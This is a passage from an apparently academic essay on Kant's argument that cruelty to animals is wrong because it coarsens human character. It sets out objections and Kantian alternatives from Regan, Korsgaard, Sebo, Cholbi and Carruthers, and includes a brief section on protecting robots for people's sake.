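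Step 1 makes it harder to say how Kant's argument demeans anything. A man who is kind to his dog only for practice still feeds and walks it, so he doesn't thwart it and doesn't seem to wrong it, even by Schopenhauer's standard. The demeaning part must be the belief behind his kindness, that the dog counts for nothing in itself, and this belief is an insult only if it is false. For example, saying that a midwife's doll is just a doll doesn't insult it, because the statement is true.

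Baranzke defends Kant by pointing to where he placed the prohibition on cruelty. He listed it among the *perfect* duties to oneself, which forbid certain acts outright. He did not list it among duties to other people, or among the imperfect duties to oneself, which concern self-improvement and leave some latitude. She infers that the prohibition is meant neither to benefit other people nor to train the agent. She also thinks it is far from trivial, because Kant treats duties to oneself as the foundation of all other duties.

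This answers the remark about practice well, but Kant's classification doesn't change the reason he gives in the section itself, that sympathy is useful in dealing with other people. And if Baranzke is right, the man spares his dog out of respect for himself, which sounds more dignified than doing it for practice but still isn't for the dog's sake.

The claim about character need not demean anyone if it is only one reason among several. Wolf points out that Jeremy Bentham, famous for asking whether animals can suffer, also used the indirect argument. In a French text edited by Étienne Dumont, Bentham says that overcoming cruelty to animals helps cultivate benevolence in general. The charge that he treats animals as mere practice for kindness to people hardly fits, since he already counted their pain. Schopenhauer also says that nobody who is cruel to animals can be a good man. He objects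 to Kant's further claim that people owe animals nothing.

### What happens to the dog

Regan objects that indirect duty views give the wrong kind of reason for not harming animals. If your neighbour kicks your dog, such a view implies that the neighbour wrongs you and not the dog. Regan considers two defences of this view. The first is that the dog feels nothing, but Regan thinks that anyone who says so would have to say the same about human beings. The second is that the dog feels pain but only human pain matters. Regan replies that "Pain is pain wherever it occurs". If kicking you would wrong you because it hurts you, then the dog's pain can't be irrelevant when the neighbour kicks the dog.

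In this essay Regan criticises views based on property, on upset owners and on contracts, but the complaint also applies to views based on character. Suppose the neighbour who kicked your dog wants to make amends. If he damaged your property, he can pay the vet's bill, and if he upset you, he can apologise. If the problem is what the kick did to his character, he can work on his temper. He has nothing to make up to the dog on any of these views.

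Kant would again reply that kicking a person is wrong because of her rational nature. Regan again answers with the example of young children, whom a torturer surely wrongs.

A defender could also say that as long as people leave the dog alone, their reason makes no difference to it. Likewise, a carthorse spared a beating by a law was no worse off if lawmakers passed it to protect human character. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from a German reference centre for bioethics, states that the argument underlay early animal protection laws. Baranzke adds that Kant influenced German animal protection law in the nineteenth century as much as Bentham influenced British law.

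But the reason matters when protecting people's characters and protecting animals call for different things. Suppose a laboratory has to hurt its dogs and worries about the effect on its staff. It could give the dogs painkillers, or breed dogs that suffer just as much but never show it. If people harden by getting used to signs of pain, as the explanation from habit suggests, breeding such dogs might protect the staff as well as painkillers would. Yet almost everyone would find this solution horrible, and the obvious explanation is that the dogs would still be in pain.

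The causal version has trouble with this case. Its defender could say that the staff would know about the pain and might harden themselves by ignoring it, but that would only make it wrong to tell the staff, not wrong to hurt the dogs. The expressive version does better, because a director who chose silent dogs over painkillers would show appalling indifference to suffering. Its defender still has to explain why that indifference is a fault if the suffering itself gives nobody a reason to prevent it.

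Vets are a more ordinary example. Wolf argues that a dentist may hurt patients because they consent, but that people may hurt a being that can't consent, such as a small child or an animal, only for its own benefit. A vet who sets a dog's broken leg has to ignore its yelps, and over a career she probably ignores more of them than most tormentors do. If tormenting a dog were wrong only because it gets people used to yelping, vets would be a bigger worry than cruel boys. A defender can fairly reply that the vet and the boy form different habits, because she is practising care and he is practising indifference. But she counts as caring for the dog because she is trying to do it good, and it is hard to explain why that matters so much morally without giving the dog's good some weight.

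Regan also thinks the fundamental wrong is a system that lets people view animals as resources, and that better treatment, such as more straw and space for a veal calf, would not change that. An as-if right seems open to the same criticism. People who grant it may treat the dog very well, but they still think it exists for their benefit, and they have added their own moral improvement to its uses, alongside herding and guarding.

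### The same complaint about machines

Some philosophers of technology make a similar complaint about protecting robots for the sake of human character. Flattery quotes three of them:

- Mark Coeckelbergh (2010) has the intuition that both the motive and the justification for moral consideration should come at least partly from the well-being or status of the being that receives it, and not from ours alone.
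- John-Stewart Gordon (2020) finds it a "great weakness" that "the object of morality itself is not granted any moral claim".
- David Gunkel (2018) criticises the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who would extend legal protection to social robots mainly for people's sake. He says that her proposal "instrumentalizes others".

Flattery replies that these critics ignore the assumptions of the people who apply the argument to robots, namely that a being needs sentience to have moral status and that robots don't have it. If so, a robot is not an "other" whom anyone could reduce to an instrument, and it has no moral claim to overlook. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject these assumptions because they think that moral status depends on how beings relate to each other and not on their inner properties. Flattery says that they should then argue against the assumptions, and that it is unfair to reject the argument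 just for depending on them.

This seems right about machines that feel nothing, but not as a general answer. Suppose a slave-owner says that flogging slaves is wrong only because it makes the overseers violent at home. He assumes that slaves have no moral status, but one can object to his explanation without first refuting that assumption. The explanation is so obviously wrong that it counts against the assumption. Judgements about *why* an act is wrong can therefore be evidence about who has moral status. Someone who is sure that torturing a dog is wrong because of what happens to the dog has evidence of this kind against Kant. The evidence is weaker than in the case of the slaves, because thoughtful people disagree more about dogs, but someone who relies on it isn't simply assuming what is in dispute.

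There is much less evidence of this kind for a robot. Suppose a toy company finds that children are getting used to the yelps of its robot dog, and removes the yelp. If the robot feels nothing, this solves the whole problem, because nobody is left in pain. Flattery himself recommends that, other things being equal, designers should make robots look less sentient. That is sensible advice for machines without feelings, but following it in the laboratory would mean silencing dogs that are still in pain. So the complaint has force only if the being has moral status, and it is much stronger for dogs than for machines that feel nothing. If a machine did feel pain, or if Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right about relationships, the complaint could apply to machines too.

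Coeckelbergh's demand is also easier to meet for animals. He asks only that the being's own well-being or status be part of the reason for protecting it, and someone who worries about cruelty to dogs can add the dogs' pain to her reasons, as Bentham did. A machine that feels nothing has no well-being to add, so anyone who wants to meet his demand has to find another basis for the machine's moral status.

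For animals, a critic can combine this complaint with the charge of inconsistency. Flattery quotes the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2011), who says that Kant's argument becomes stronger the more a machine resembles a human being in function or appearance. Presumably the same is true of animals. To explain why cruelty to dogs would affect how people treat each other, a defender will therefore stress how much dogs resemble us. But the resemblance includes real pain, so the stronger his explanation, the more the dog itself seems to be wronged. Playing down the resemblance makes the argument sound less insulting but leaves him less able to explain why cruelty to dogs coarsens people.

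This makes it harder for Kant to claim, without independent grounds, that only reason counts. Someone who argues for protecting unfeeling robots doesn't have this problem, because the robots resemble us only outwardly.

### Whether the motive survives the justification

Another reply uses Carruthers's distinction between a kind person's motive, which can be concern for the dog itself, and the justification for valuing that motive. This answers Schopenhauer's remark about practice, since nobody has to feed the dog as an exercise. But it doesn't address Coeckelbergh's intuition, which concerns the justification as well as the motive, or settle whether a person who knows the justification can keep the motive.

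Someone who accepts the argument from human character can often still treat a being well for its own sake. A man may know that having friends is good for his health and still visit a friend in hospital for the friend's sake. Kant's admiration for how Leibniz treated the worm suggests that he managed something similar with animals. But the hospital visitor also believes that his friend matters. A closer comparison would be a man who believes that his friends matter *only* because they are good for his health. He might still be fond of them, but it is hard to see why he would visit the hospital in a week when he had already had plenty of company.

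Suppose a woman's old dog needs an expensive operation to spare it months of pain. She loves the dog, but she has read Carruthers and thinks he is right. As long as she acts on impulse, the theory makes no difference. But a large bill makes people stop and think, and when she does, she can't count the dog's pain as a moral reason in itself. She can only ask whether refusing would make her treat people worse, or would show a fault that matters in dealing with them. She might reasonably decide that one refusal, made with real regret, would do neither.

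The dog's owner may well pay for the operation anyway. People spend a lot on gardens and vintage cars without thinking they owe anything to a garden or a car. But she would have to see the operation as something she does out of fondness for the dog, and if her fondness faded, she could decide against it without feeling that she had let the dog down. So her motive for helping can survive, but it is least reliable when help is expensive or she no longer cares about the dog, which is when the dog needs it most.

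A defender could suggest that most people needn't know the justification. Parents could go on telling children not to pull the cat's tail because it hurts the cat. That reason is true, and giving it would preserve the children's concern for the cat. But many of them would grow up thinking that they owe something to the cat. The defender believes this is false, and he would be relying on their not finding out.

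The reply is weakest for machines. A person can give a dog water for its own sake, because the water makes the dog better off. If she knows that a robot feels nothing and has no welfare, she cannot do anything for its sake, though she may still feel uneasy about kicking it. Defenders of the argument therefore have to answer the critics' complaint about robots as Flattery does, by denying that there is anyone to demean.

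### Whether the argument insults people

The coarsening argument may also seem insulting to the people whose characters it is meant to protect. An adult who kicks his dog knows that his daughter isn't a dog, and he may resent the suggestion that he will forget it. Nozick had such people in mind when he doubted that anyone who keeps the difference clearly in mind would go on from harming animals to harming people.

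If the effect works through habit, the argument doesn't have to assume that anybody is confused. A man who has given up drinking may stay out of pubs because he knows how easily he could start again. He doesn't think he is stupid, and a friend who suggests meeting somewhere else doesn't insult him. It isn't demeaning to tell people that their habits can override their beliefs if this is true of nearly everyone.

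Flattery mentions a different way people might lose out. Joanna Bryson, who writes on the ethics of AI, argued in 2010 that treating robots as similar to people, for example by giving them rights, in effect dehumanises people and diverts care and resources from them. This is an objection to protecting robots on *any* grounds, but it seems weaker against as-if rights than against rights that robots are supposed to deserve. A museum that forbids visitors to touch a statue doesn't treat the statue as the visitors' equal. Similarly, a law that protected robots openly for people's sake need not treat them as people's equals, though it could still cost money that might have gone to people.

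The complaint is most serious when people use the argument to judge others. Locke and Kant believed that English law kept butchers off juries. If it did, and the work had not in fact hardened them, the rule treated a whole trade as morally damaged for no good reason. Slaughterhouse workers could make the same complaint today, because the evidence about how the work affects them is mixed. They do the job for customers who would rather not do it themselves, and it would be unfair for those customers to regard them as dangerous. Flattery's reply doesn't help here, because everyone agrees that slaughterhouse workers have moral status.

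## Kantian arguments for duties owed to animals themselves

A philosopher who finds the coarsening argument inadequate can still accept the rest of Kant's ethics. Kant's principle that people must always treat humanity as an end, and never merely as a means, explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with her organs. Many philosophers want to keep that principle but also believe that people owe something to animals. Fieldhouse thinks that the indirect theory fails, and that Kant's followers must therefore either accept that they have no duties regarding animals or build a new Kantian theory.

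Cholbi argues more specifically that Kant gets the order of explanation backwards. Kant holds that disregarding an animal's welfare is wrong because it misuses one's moral agency, whereas Cholbi thinks it misuses one's moral agency because it wrongs the animal. If a Kantian theory could show this, a dog's protection would no longer be an as-if right.

### Korsgaard on what people value in themselves

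The most developed attempt is by Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*. She begins by asking how Kant can know that rational beings are ends in themselves. He can't just claim to see that reason has a special value, because he denied that people have that kind of insight into the nature of things. On her reading, he looks instead for what people must take for granted whenever they choose anything. Her argument goes roughly like this:

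1. A rational being pursues an end only if she takes it to be good absolutely, so that everyone has some reason to help her achieve it.
2. Most of the things she pursues, such as food and comfort, are in themselves only good *for her*.
3. So in pursuing them she treats what is good for her as good absolutely, and thereby claims to be an end in itself.
4. She makes this claim simply as a being for whom things can be good or bad.
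5. Animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
6. So her own choices commit her to regarding animals as ends in themselves.

An egoist could reject step 1 and say that his ends give nobody else a reason to act. But he would also be rejecting this Kantian case for duties to people, and Korsgaard is writing for readers who already accept that people have claims on each other.

In step 4, Korsgaard departs from Kant, who thought that people value themselves as makers of moral law. She replies with the example of growing vegetables. Someone who decides to grow them commits herself to weeding later, even on days when she doesn't feel like it. When she weeds, she respects a law she made for herself. But she couldn't have respected that law before she made it, so respect for it can't be why she chose to grow vegetables. Her only reason for that choice was that vegetables would be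 good for her. Korsgaard adds that food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for people because people are animals, not because they can reason.

She limits step 5 to creatures with a point of view. Riding the brakes is bad for a car only because people want the car to work. Rain is good for weeds whatever people want, but a weed has no point of view from which anything matters to it.

The main objection is that people might value their animal nature only as the animal nature of *rational* beings. Suppose a club member arrives hungry and expects lunch. His hunger explains why lunch would be good for him, but he assumes only that the club should feed hungry members, not everyone who is hungry. Similarly, a woman with a headache might assume that the pain of rational beings matters and deny, without contradicting herself, that a dog's pain does.

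Korsgaard considers something close to this and answers that nothing in the argument requires the restriction. Only rational beings have to make the assumption, but it could still be about other beings too. That seems right, and it is awkward for Kant, because he would need a reason for the restriction that doesn't depend on special insight into the value of reason. But an unsupported restriction isn't necessarily inconsistent. A Kantian who says that people make claims only on behalf of those who can make claims in return may be ungenerous, but it isn't clear that she contradicts herself when she treats her own pain as worth relieving.

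Müller (2022) raises a different objection in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*. He says that Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea that direct duties hold only between parties who can morally constrain each other, which no animal can do. He concludes that her duties "towards" animals are direct in name only, and that her account greatly expands Kant's indirect view.

Korsgaard accepts that a dog can't constrain anyone by its will. But she points out that, for Kant, even another person can obligate me only because my own will commits me to respecting her choices. If my will also commits me to treating beings with interests as ends, then animals can obligate me too, through their natures instead of their wills.

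Whether such a duty counts as owed to the dog may depend partly on what we mean by "owed". The basis of the duty matters more, and Korsgaard bases it on the fact that things can go well or badly for the dog. A laboratory that bred dogs unable to show their pain would still breach this duty. In that respect, her view is much further from Kant's than Müller's description suggests.

### From moral claims to legal rights

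Kant's political philosophy also makes animal rights hard to defend. He thought that a legal right authorises force, and that only the protection of freedom can justify force. Animals don't choose their own way of life, so they seem to have no freedom for the law to protect. Kant also assumed that people can own them. In an essay on early human history, he imagines the first human being telling a sheep that nature gave it a pelt for his use.

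Korsgaard asks what entitles him to the pelt. Kant's theory of property starts from people's need to use things. A farmer can't freely grow wheat if anyone may plant beans in the same field, so people must be able to make enforceable claims to land. But no one can bind everyone else just by announcing a claim. Kant therefore supposes that, before any division into property, all human beings possess the earth in common. He defends this without appealing to the Bible, on the grounds that each person has a right to be wherever nature or chance has placed him and has to use the earth to live.

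Korsgaard replies that sheep also find themselves on the earth and have to use it to live. Without some special insight into humanity's place in the universe, it is arbitrary to suppose that the earth belongs only to people. Animals then share the earth with people, rather than being part of what is shared out. A Kantian could avoid this conclusion by giving up the idea of common possession, but then people would hold animals by power alone. Kant thought it wrong for one person to be completely subject to another's will, even if the stronger person behaves well, and he made ending such domination the purpose of law. Korsgaard concludes that people can be rightly related to animals only by granting them some legal rights.

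The obvious objection is that a sheep lacks the freedom Kant meant. Korsgaard answers that if this is just the freedom to use one's body to make a decent life where one is, then animals have it. But this changes why domination is wrong. A kindly master wrongs a slave because he can override her judgement about how to live, even if he never does. A sheep makes no such judgements, so it is less clear that a kindly shepherd wrongs it. Korsgaard also cites factory farms and laboratories to show what unchecked power leads to. That is a strong reason for legal protection, but it rests on the harm done to animals and would be just as strong without Kant's theory of property.

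She leaves open which rights animals should have, but suggests duties to preserve habitats and a right of domestic animals not to be starved, and thinks people may have no right to animals' bodies. In *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, she argues that animals hold rights in the first instance against humanity as a group, because humanity collectively controls what happens to them. Individuals' duties derive from the group's, although she thinks individuals also have a duty to avoid cruelty. The law could give animals some rights without reclassifying them as persons, a term she reserves for beings that can govern themselves by standards of right and wrong. It could instead recognise a third category, neither persons nor property.

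This structure may help with one of the difficulties she lists. People in cold climates once needed furs to survive, and some poor farmers today can't afford to give up their livestock. It sounds harsh to say that all these people violated rights, as slave-owners did. If animals' claims are primarily claims on humanity, one might say that humanity as a whole owes them better treatment without blaming each herdsman for failing to provide it.

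### Sebo on the human body

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, also appeals to the animal side of human nature, but he argues from what would follow if it didn't count. He grants for the sake of argument that no animal is rational. His target is the usual reading of Kant's principle about humanity, on which a being must have reason in order to have moral status. The argument can be put like this:

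1. Only rational nature is an end in itself.
2. So people have direct duties only to the rational nature in a person. They must not insult it, for example by lying or mockery, or damage the bodily processes on which it depends.
3. Cutting off someone's arm doesn't hinder her capacity to reason.
4. So people have only an indirect duty not to cut off her arm.

Sebo calls the result ridiculous because surgeons would have a direct duty not to use anaesthetics, which interrupt reasoning, but only an indirect duty not to amputate patients' limbs against their will. The result also conflicts with Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will as universal laws. Sebo thinks this principle forbids assault directly, and Kant held that the two principles were basically the same.

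Sebo rejects the reply that a person's body matters because it houses her reason, since a dog doesn't acquire moral status by living in the same building as a human being. He concludes that reason is enough for moral status but isn't necessary for it. In his view, people have direct duties regarding each other's bodily needs and desires, and the same needs and desires must count when they belong to animals.

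The argument fails as it stands because step 2 overlooks that respecting someone's rational nature also means respecting her decisions, including those about her own body. If a man cuts off a woman's arm against her will, he treats her will as if it didn't count, even if she reasons as well as ever afterwards. The surgeon who gives her an anaesthetic, by contrast, acts with her consent. Sebo compares losing an arm to losing a car, since both leave a person able to set new ends, but stealing her car also wrongs her directly, because it too disregards her will.

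Another reply could draw on Craig's *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature*, which argues that in Kant's theory of human nature, reason and animality are entwined and both contribute to a good human life. If so, a person's body does more than house her reason, which would help to explain why her arm matters without giving any status to a dog's leg.

Still, Sebo's example suggests that consent doesn't fully explain why some acts are worse than others. Suppose one man trims a sleeping stranger's hair and another breaks a sleeping stranger's arm. Neither asked permission, but the second did something far worse. A Kantian can reply that people object much more strongly to broken arms than to haircuts, but they object because a broken arm hurts and keeps them from doing things they want to do. A broken leg does the same to a dog. Sebo hasn't shown that Kant leaves human beings with only indirect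 moral status, but he does make it harder to believe that pain matters only when a rational being objects to it.

### Fragments of reason and the value of animal welfare

Wood (1998), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*, tries to account for duties to animals while keeping rational nature as the source of all moral claims. He drops Kant's assumption that people respect rational nature only by respecting some person who has it. As Cholbi reports the argument, animals have part of the "infrastructure" of rational nature, presumably including desire and feeling. Anyone who respects rational nature should therefore also respect fragments or preconditions of it in beings that lack the whole.

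Skidmore and the philosopher Emer O'Hagan both object that respecting rational agency doesn't seem to require respecting its conditions or components. This is clearest for conditions, since nobody can reason without oxygen, but people don't owe oxygen any respect. The case for respecting components is stronger, since scholars treasure even a torn scrap of a poem by Sappho. But a dog's desires differ from the scrap because they were never part of the whole that gives the scrap its value, which in their case would be someone's reason.

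A defender of Wood could reply that respecting a person already includes caring about her desires and her pain. It would be strange to care about these in a person and be completely indifferent to them in a creature that has them but lacks reason. This is a better argument, but it seems to rest on the desires and the pain themselves, and it is unclear why their connection with reason still matters.

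Cholbi gives up the assumption that all value depends on reason. For Kant, everything good is either a good will or good only when a good will accompanies it. Cholbi thinks animal welfare is neither. If a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life is going well, and nobody's good or bad will affects that. Asking how the cheetah's welfare relates to a good will is like asking whether Paris is north or south of a plain on the moon. He concludes that animal welfare is good for its own sake and can be the basis of a direct duty.

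The duty is imperfect, like the duty to help other people. Everyone must make animal welfare one of their ends, but nobody has to rescue every mistreated animal. Cholbi thinks the duty rules out making animals suffer for entertainment or farming them in miserable conditions, though it doesn't require vegetarianism. He also thinks animal welfare has what Kant calls a "price", meaning that something equivalent can replace it, rather than a "dignity", which has no equivalent. People may therefore cull or sterilise some animals for the greater good of others, though they may not treat other people this way, and a hiker may shoot a bear to save a child.

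Many Kantians will object that nothing becomes a duty just by being good, because on their view things are good only if reason approves of them. Cholbi replies that reason might approve of some values without creating them. But he admits that he has no positive argument that the value of animal welfare gives rise to a duty, beyond saying that moral agents must respond appropriately to what is good. He shows that a Kantian could accept direct duties to animals without losing much of Kant's ethics, but he gives someone who doubts that there are such duties little reason to change her mind.

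Even if people have a duty to promote animal welfare, they might not owe it to any particular animal. Cholbi answers that if people fail in this duty, only the animals could be wronged. This assumes that breaking a duty always wrongs someone. A person who thinks everyone should help preserve great paintings may deny that neglecting the paintings wrongs anyone.

A direct duty doesn't always protect an animal better than an indirect one. Suppose the man in Kant's example shoots his worn-out dog painlessly, then gives a good home to a puppy that would otherwise have had a miserable life. Total animal welfare may well have gone up. If the man's duty is only to promote welfare, and one animal's welfare can make up for another's, it is hard to see how Cholbi could object. Kant denied that the man owed the dog anything, but still condemned him for ingratitude.

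### Whether the indirect view needs replacing

Some Kantians, including Sargentis, think that Kant's own view is adequate when read properly. They usually reject the causal version or give it a smaller role. Svoboda (2014), in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, treats the causal version as the orthodox reading of Kant. He accepts that it faces damaging objections, including that it misidentifies people's reasons for treating animals well and supports only weak obligations. He then develops another view, which he argues avoids the usual objections. On this view the duties are still indirect, but they strictly forbid knowingly causing any organism unnecessary harm.

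The duty is more demanding if it is read as a duty to oneself, because it still holds when other people are safe. Baranzke connects it with Kant's account of human dignity, and Korsgaard quotes Kant's remark that failing to show animals love, gratitude and compassion is "demeaning to ourselves". According to Cholbi, Lara Denis is among the Kantians who believe that Kant's position would condemn factory farming. Patrick Kain points out how much Kant granted animals, including desires and some ability to represent the world to themselves. Chapsal Escudero (2024) argues that indirect duties are enough for a strong defence of animal welfare, because people need compassion and sympathy to fulfil them.

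These defenders can also question the demand for direct duties. *Kantian duties towards nature* (2006) argues that critics who want to adjust moral theory to fit their intuitions assume that the intuitions are sound. Most people feel that the man wrongs his dog, but people have been wrong about such things before. The warning is fair, but it also applies to defenders who recommend Kant's view because its verdicts on cruelty sound right.

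The hard part for the indirect view is explaining which harm is unnecessary. Suppose a farmer can sell eggs slightly more cheaply by keeping his hens in cages. The effect on his character doesn't settle whether cheaper eggs are worth the hens' suffering, since he may be a gentle man who regrets the cages. A defender can plausibly reply that a person of good character would not accept so much suffering for so little, but such a person would presumably decide by considering how badly the hens suffer. The more closely the indirect duty follows the animals' interests, the less it differs in practice from a direct one.

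In a later paper inspired by Korsgaard, Svoboda argues that a Kantian approach can support direct duties to non-human nature. Korsgaard's argument covers only creatures with a point of view, so it supports no direct duty to an oak. Svoboda's earlier view has an advantage here because it forbids needlessly harming any organism, including an oak, without claiming that the oak can be wronged.

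## How far the argument reaches among animals, infants and the dead

An as-if right exists to prevent damage to human character, so it has no point where there is none to prevent. Every version of the coarsening argument clearly covers a dog that someone torments for fun. Caged hens, fish and newborn babies are harder cases, and what the argument implies about them depends mostly on facts about the people who handle them.

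### Killing, farming and hunting

Carruthers works through the hard cases about animals in *Contractualism and Character*, beginning with the common belief that it is wrong to make an animal suffer unnecessarily. He counts suffering as unnecessary when people cause it for no reason, for a trivial reason or because they enjoy it. By this standard, a driver acts cruelly if she runs over a dog and leaves it howling because she is late for the hairdresser, or because it never occurs to her to stop.

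Carruthers thinks painless killing is different, because when we sympathise with someone who has died, we consider her death from her own point of view and think of the plans it cut short. He says this explains why many people feel less of this sympathy for a baby, or for an old man who is ready to die. In his view animals have no long-term plans and no desire to go on living, so a person can be unmoved by the painless death of a pig without being cruel.

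Carruthers admits that one could sympathise with the pig over the pleasures it will now miss. He replies that sympathy over a person's death doesn't normally focus on missed pleasures, so lacking such sympathy for the pig shows no fault. That seems doubtful. When a two-year-old dies, most people think she has lost a great deal because she would have enjoyed so much, even though she had very few plans. If feeling nothing about her loss is a fault, it isn't obvious why feeling nothing about a young pig's loss is not. Carruthers's reasoning also gives no grounds for criticising the man who shoots his old dog cleanly, unless one adds, as Kant does, that the man is ungrateful.

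Factory farms and laboratories do make animals suffer, so Carruthers relies on the motives of the people who work in them. He claims that almost any legitimate, nontrivial motive is enough to separate an act from a generally cruel disposition. His example is Candy, who lives with her grandfather in a Canadian cabin that is snowed in for two months every winter. When he dies and his body begins to smell, she cuts it into pieces small enough to throw out of the only window that still opens. Carruthers thinks she does nothing wrong, since a woman who loved her grandfather deeply could do the same. Likewise, a technician who tests detergents on animals is earning a living, and may be as kind as anyone at home. Carruthers expects such workers to limit the animals' pain where they can do so cheaply.

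Candy does this once, while the technician hurts animals every day and may become callous. Carruthers answers that human beings are "more discriminating" than this worry implies. He may be right, but his claim is about psychology, and the research on slaughterhouse workers doesn't settle it.

Judging people by their motives also makes it very hard to criticise an industry as a whole. Carruthers accepts that the reasons for having factory farms and cosmetic tests may be trivial, such as cheaper meat. But the farm-hand needs his wages and the owner needs to stay in business, and neither motive is trivial. Carruthers therefore finds nobody to blame, because the argument allows direct criticism only of individual characters.

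Carruthers overlooks the customer who buys the cheapest eggs to save a few pence, knowing how the hens live. This customer seems to have the same sort of trivial reason that he condemns in the driver. He does consider people who have animals killed for the pleasure of eating them, but he excuses them because the killing is painless, and a painless death doesn't excuse a life in a cage. He could say that the customer never sees the hens, and that most kind people ignore much of the suffering they don't see. Still, it is odd if indifference to one dog shows a serious fault in the driver when the customer can be indifferent to many hens without fault.

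He is more critical of people who hunt for sport. Their pleasure is trivial compared with the suffering they cause, and he thinks it includes an enjoyment of power and violent domination, since anyone who enjoyed only the stalking could take a camera instead of a gun. He finds it plausible that such hunters strengthen traits that make them worse at dealing with people. He therefore objects to sport hunting but not to factory farming, even though factory farming may make far more animals suffer, and for longer. This is consistent with his theory, in which the amount of suffering does not count in itself.

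Carruthers also asks whether the distress of animal lovers could justify more protection for animals. He takes it more seriously than a prude's distress at other people's sex lives, because it comes from an admirable sympathy. But he thinks it must give way when other people's livelihoods are at stake. At most, it might be a reason to reorganise society so that nobody needs to do work that causes this distress, with compensation for those who lose by the change. He rejects that too, because millions of people are starving and he thinks concern for animals diverts attention from them. He advises animal lovers to "think about something more important", but gives no evidence that people who campaign for animals would otherwise campaign against hunger.

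### Ten hens or ten thousand

A stranger consequence of the causal version is that hurting more animals may be no worse than hurting a few. Suppose a worker's job is to burn the tips off hens' beaks, and doing it hardens him. Before he starts, his chance of one day seriously injuring another person is 2 per cent. After ten hens he is as hard as he will ever be, and the chance is 3 per cent. After ten thousand hens it is still 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which compares four ways of running the farm.

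| Who burns the beaks | Hens hurt | Expected extra injuries to people |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, ten hens | 10 | 0.01 |
| One worker, ten thousand hens | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A hundred workers, ten hens each | 1,000 | 1 |
| A machine, with nobody present | 10,000 | 0 |

On the causal version, burning the hens is wrong only because of what it leads the worker to do to people. Hurting ten hens is then as bad as hurting ten thousand, and this version gives a worker who has burned ten no reason to spare the eleventh. It also makes sharing the work among a hundred people a hundred times worse than giving it all to one, even if a tenth as many hens suffer. A farmer who wanted to respect the hens' as-if right would therefore do better to employ one worker, and better still to use a machine.

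A defender can object that real people probably don't harden completely after ten hens. Hardening might take years, and a worker might recover during his holidays. But if there is any limit to how hard a person can become, the same thing happens once he reaches it.

The other versions do somewhat better. On the duty-to-self version, the hardened worker might still have a duty to recover his sympathy, and each further hen would make this more difficult. On the expressive version, the number of hens can matter because it shows what someone is willing to accept. A farmer who would hurt ten thousand hens to save a pound seems more callous than one who would hurt ten to save the same pound, and he seems just as callous if he uses a machine. But if no hen matters for its own sake, a defender still has to explain why a person of good character would care how many are hurt.

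Whether the example is a reason to reject the causal version depends on how sure one is that burning ten thousand hens is worse than burning ten. Someone who is certain that hens have no moral status should find nothing odd in the table. Similarly, nobody thinks that a child who breaks a whole box of crayons in a temper has done ten times as much wrong as one who breaks a single crayon. But most people think that burning ten thousand hens is much worse, which is evidence that the hens' pain counts in itself. This seems to me enough to reject the causal version as a complete account of what is wrong with cruelty. Cruelty may still harden people, and anyone who also cares about the hens can keep that as an extra reason to spare them.

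### Fish and insects

If people harden by getting used to signs of pain, an angler has much less to get used to than someone who beats dogs, because a caught fish doesn't cry out. Carruthers similarly explains that butchers can be good parents because most animals look and behave so differently from us. If so, the less an animal resembles a human being, the weaker its protection should be. Protection would be strong for chimpanzees and dogs and very weak for fish, even if a fish suffers as much as a dog.

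With insects, this limit is partly an advantage. Warren (1989), in *The Moral Significance of Birth*, thinks that insects and spiders may well feel pain, because they have sense organs and central nervous systems, and because pain would help a mobile creature avoid damage. She adds that people can hardly grow crops or even gather wild food without killing some of these animals. If every sentient being were our moral equal, ploughing a field would be a massacre. A defender of the coarsening argument can reply that ploughing doesn't harm the farmer's character, because he isn't ignoring cries or enjoying pain. The defender can still condemn a boy who pulls the wings off flies to watch them struggle, because the boy is looking for signs of distress and enjoying them.

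This is close to what most people believe about insects, but the defender reaches it without asking whether insects suffer. If scientists discovered that ploughing causes beetles terrible pain, many people would think the pain mattered at least a little. On the causal version, it would matter only if farmers who knew of it and kept ploughing became more callous towards people.

### Punishing cruelty

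Early laws against cruelty to animals rested on the coarsening argument, according to DRZE, whereas many modern ones aim to protect the animal itself. The two aims can lead to different laws. Concern for hens would give lawmakers a strong reason to regulate the machine in the table, even though concern for human character alone would give them none.

The expressive version makes it hard to justify punishing anyone for how they treat animals. Carruthers thinks that hunting for sport is wrong, but that saboteurs are wrong to disrupt hunts, because we don't generally force people to improve their characters before they have violated someone's rights. Even if psychologists had a reliable test for aggressiveness, he says, it would be wrong to impose treatment on everyone with a high score. But on his theory a man who tortures his own cat hasn't violated anyone's rights either, so the same reasoning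 seems to rule out prosecuting him.

Carruthers doesn't draw this conclusion. In a lecture handout, *Contractualism on animals (2)*, he mentions prosecutions by animal protection societies without objecting to them, and says cruelty is always their basis. He might reply that a court acting under a public law has more authority than a saboteur, but that wouldn't explain what entitles lawmakers to punish a fault of character. The causal version explains this better, since a state may forbid things that endanger other people, but it depends on evidence that cruelty to animals endangers people, and that evidence is weak. Lawmakers wouldn't need it if they thought the cat had claims of its own.

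### Human beings who cannot reason

If animals lack moral status because they cannot reason, some human beings seem to lack it too. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, an unkind name for an argument about infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and people with advanced dementia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in three steps:

1. If we are justified in denying direct moral status to animals, we are justified in denying it to these human beings.
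2. We are not justified in denying it to these human beings.
3. So we are not justified in denying it to animals.

The reason for step 1 is that whichever ability animals lack, whether reason, self-government or speech, some human beings lack it too. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that if only human beings have a relevant ability, some of them lack it, and if all human beings have one, such as the ability to feel pain, most animals have it too.

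One reply is that simply being human is what counts. But then reason no longer raises people above animals, and aliens who lived and thought as we do might have no moral status. Another reply is to reject step 2 and point out how few people it concerns. Infants will be able to reason later, and people with dementia had wishes about their own future when they were well. But some human beings have no such past or future, and most people think that the pain of a severely disabled baby is reason enough not to hurt it. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in 1974 that a being can have rights as long as someone else can represent its interests, which covers babies, though it is hard to see how this view could exclude dogs.

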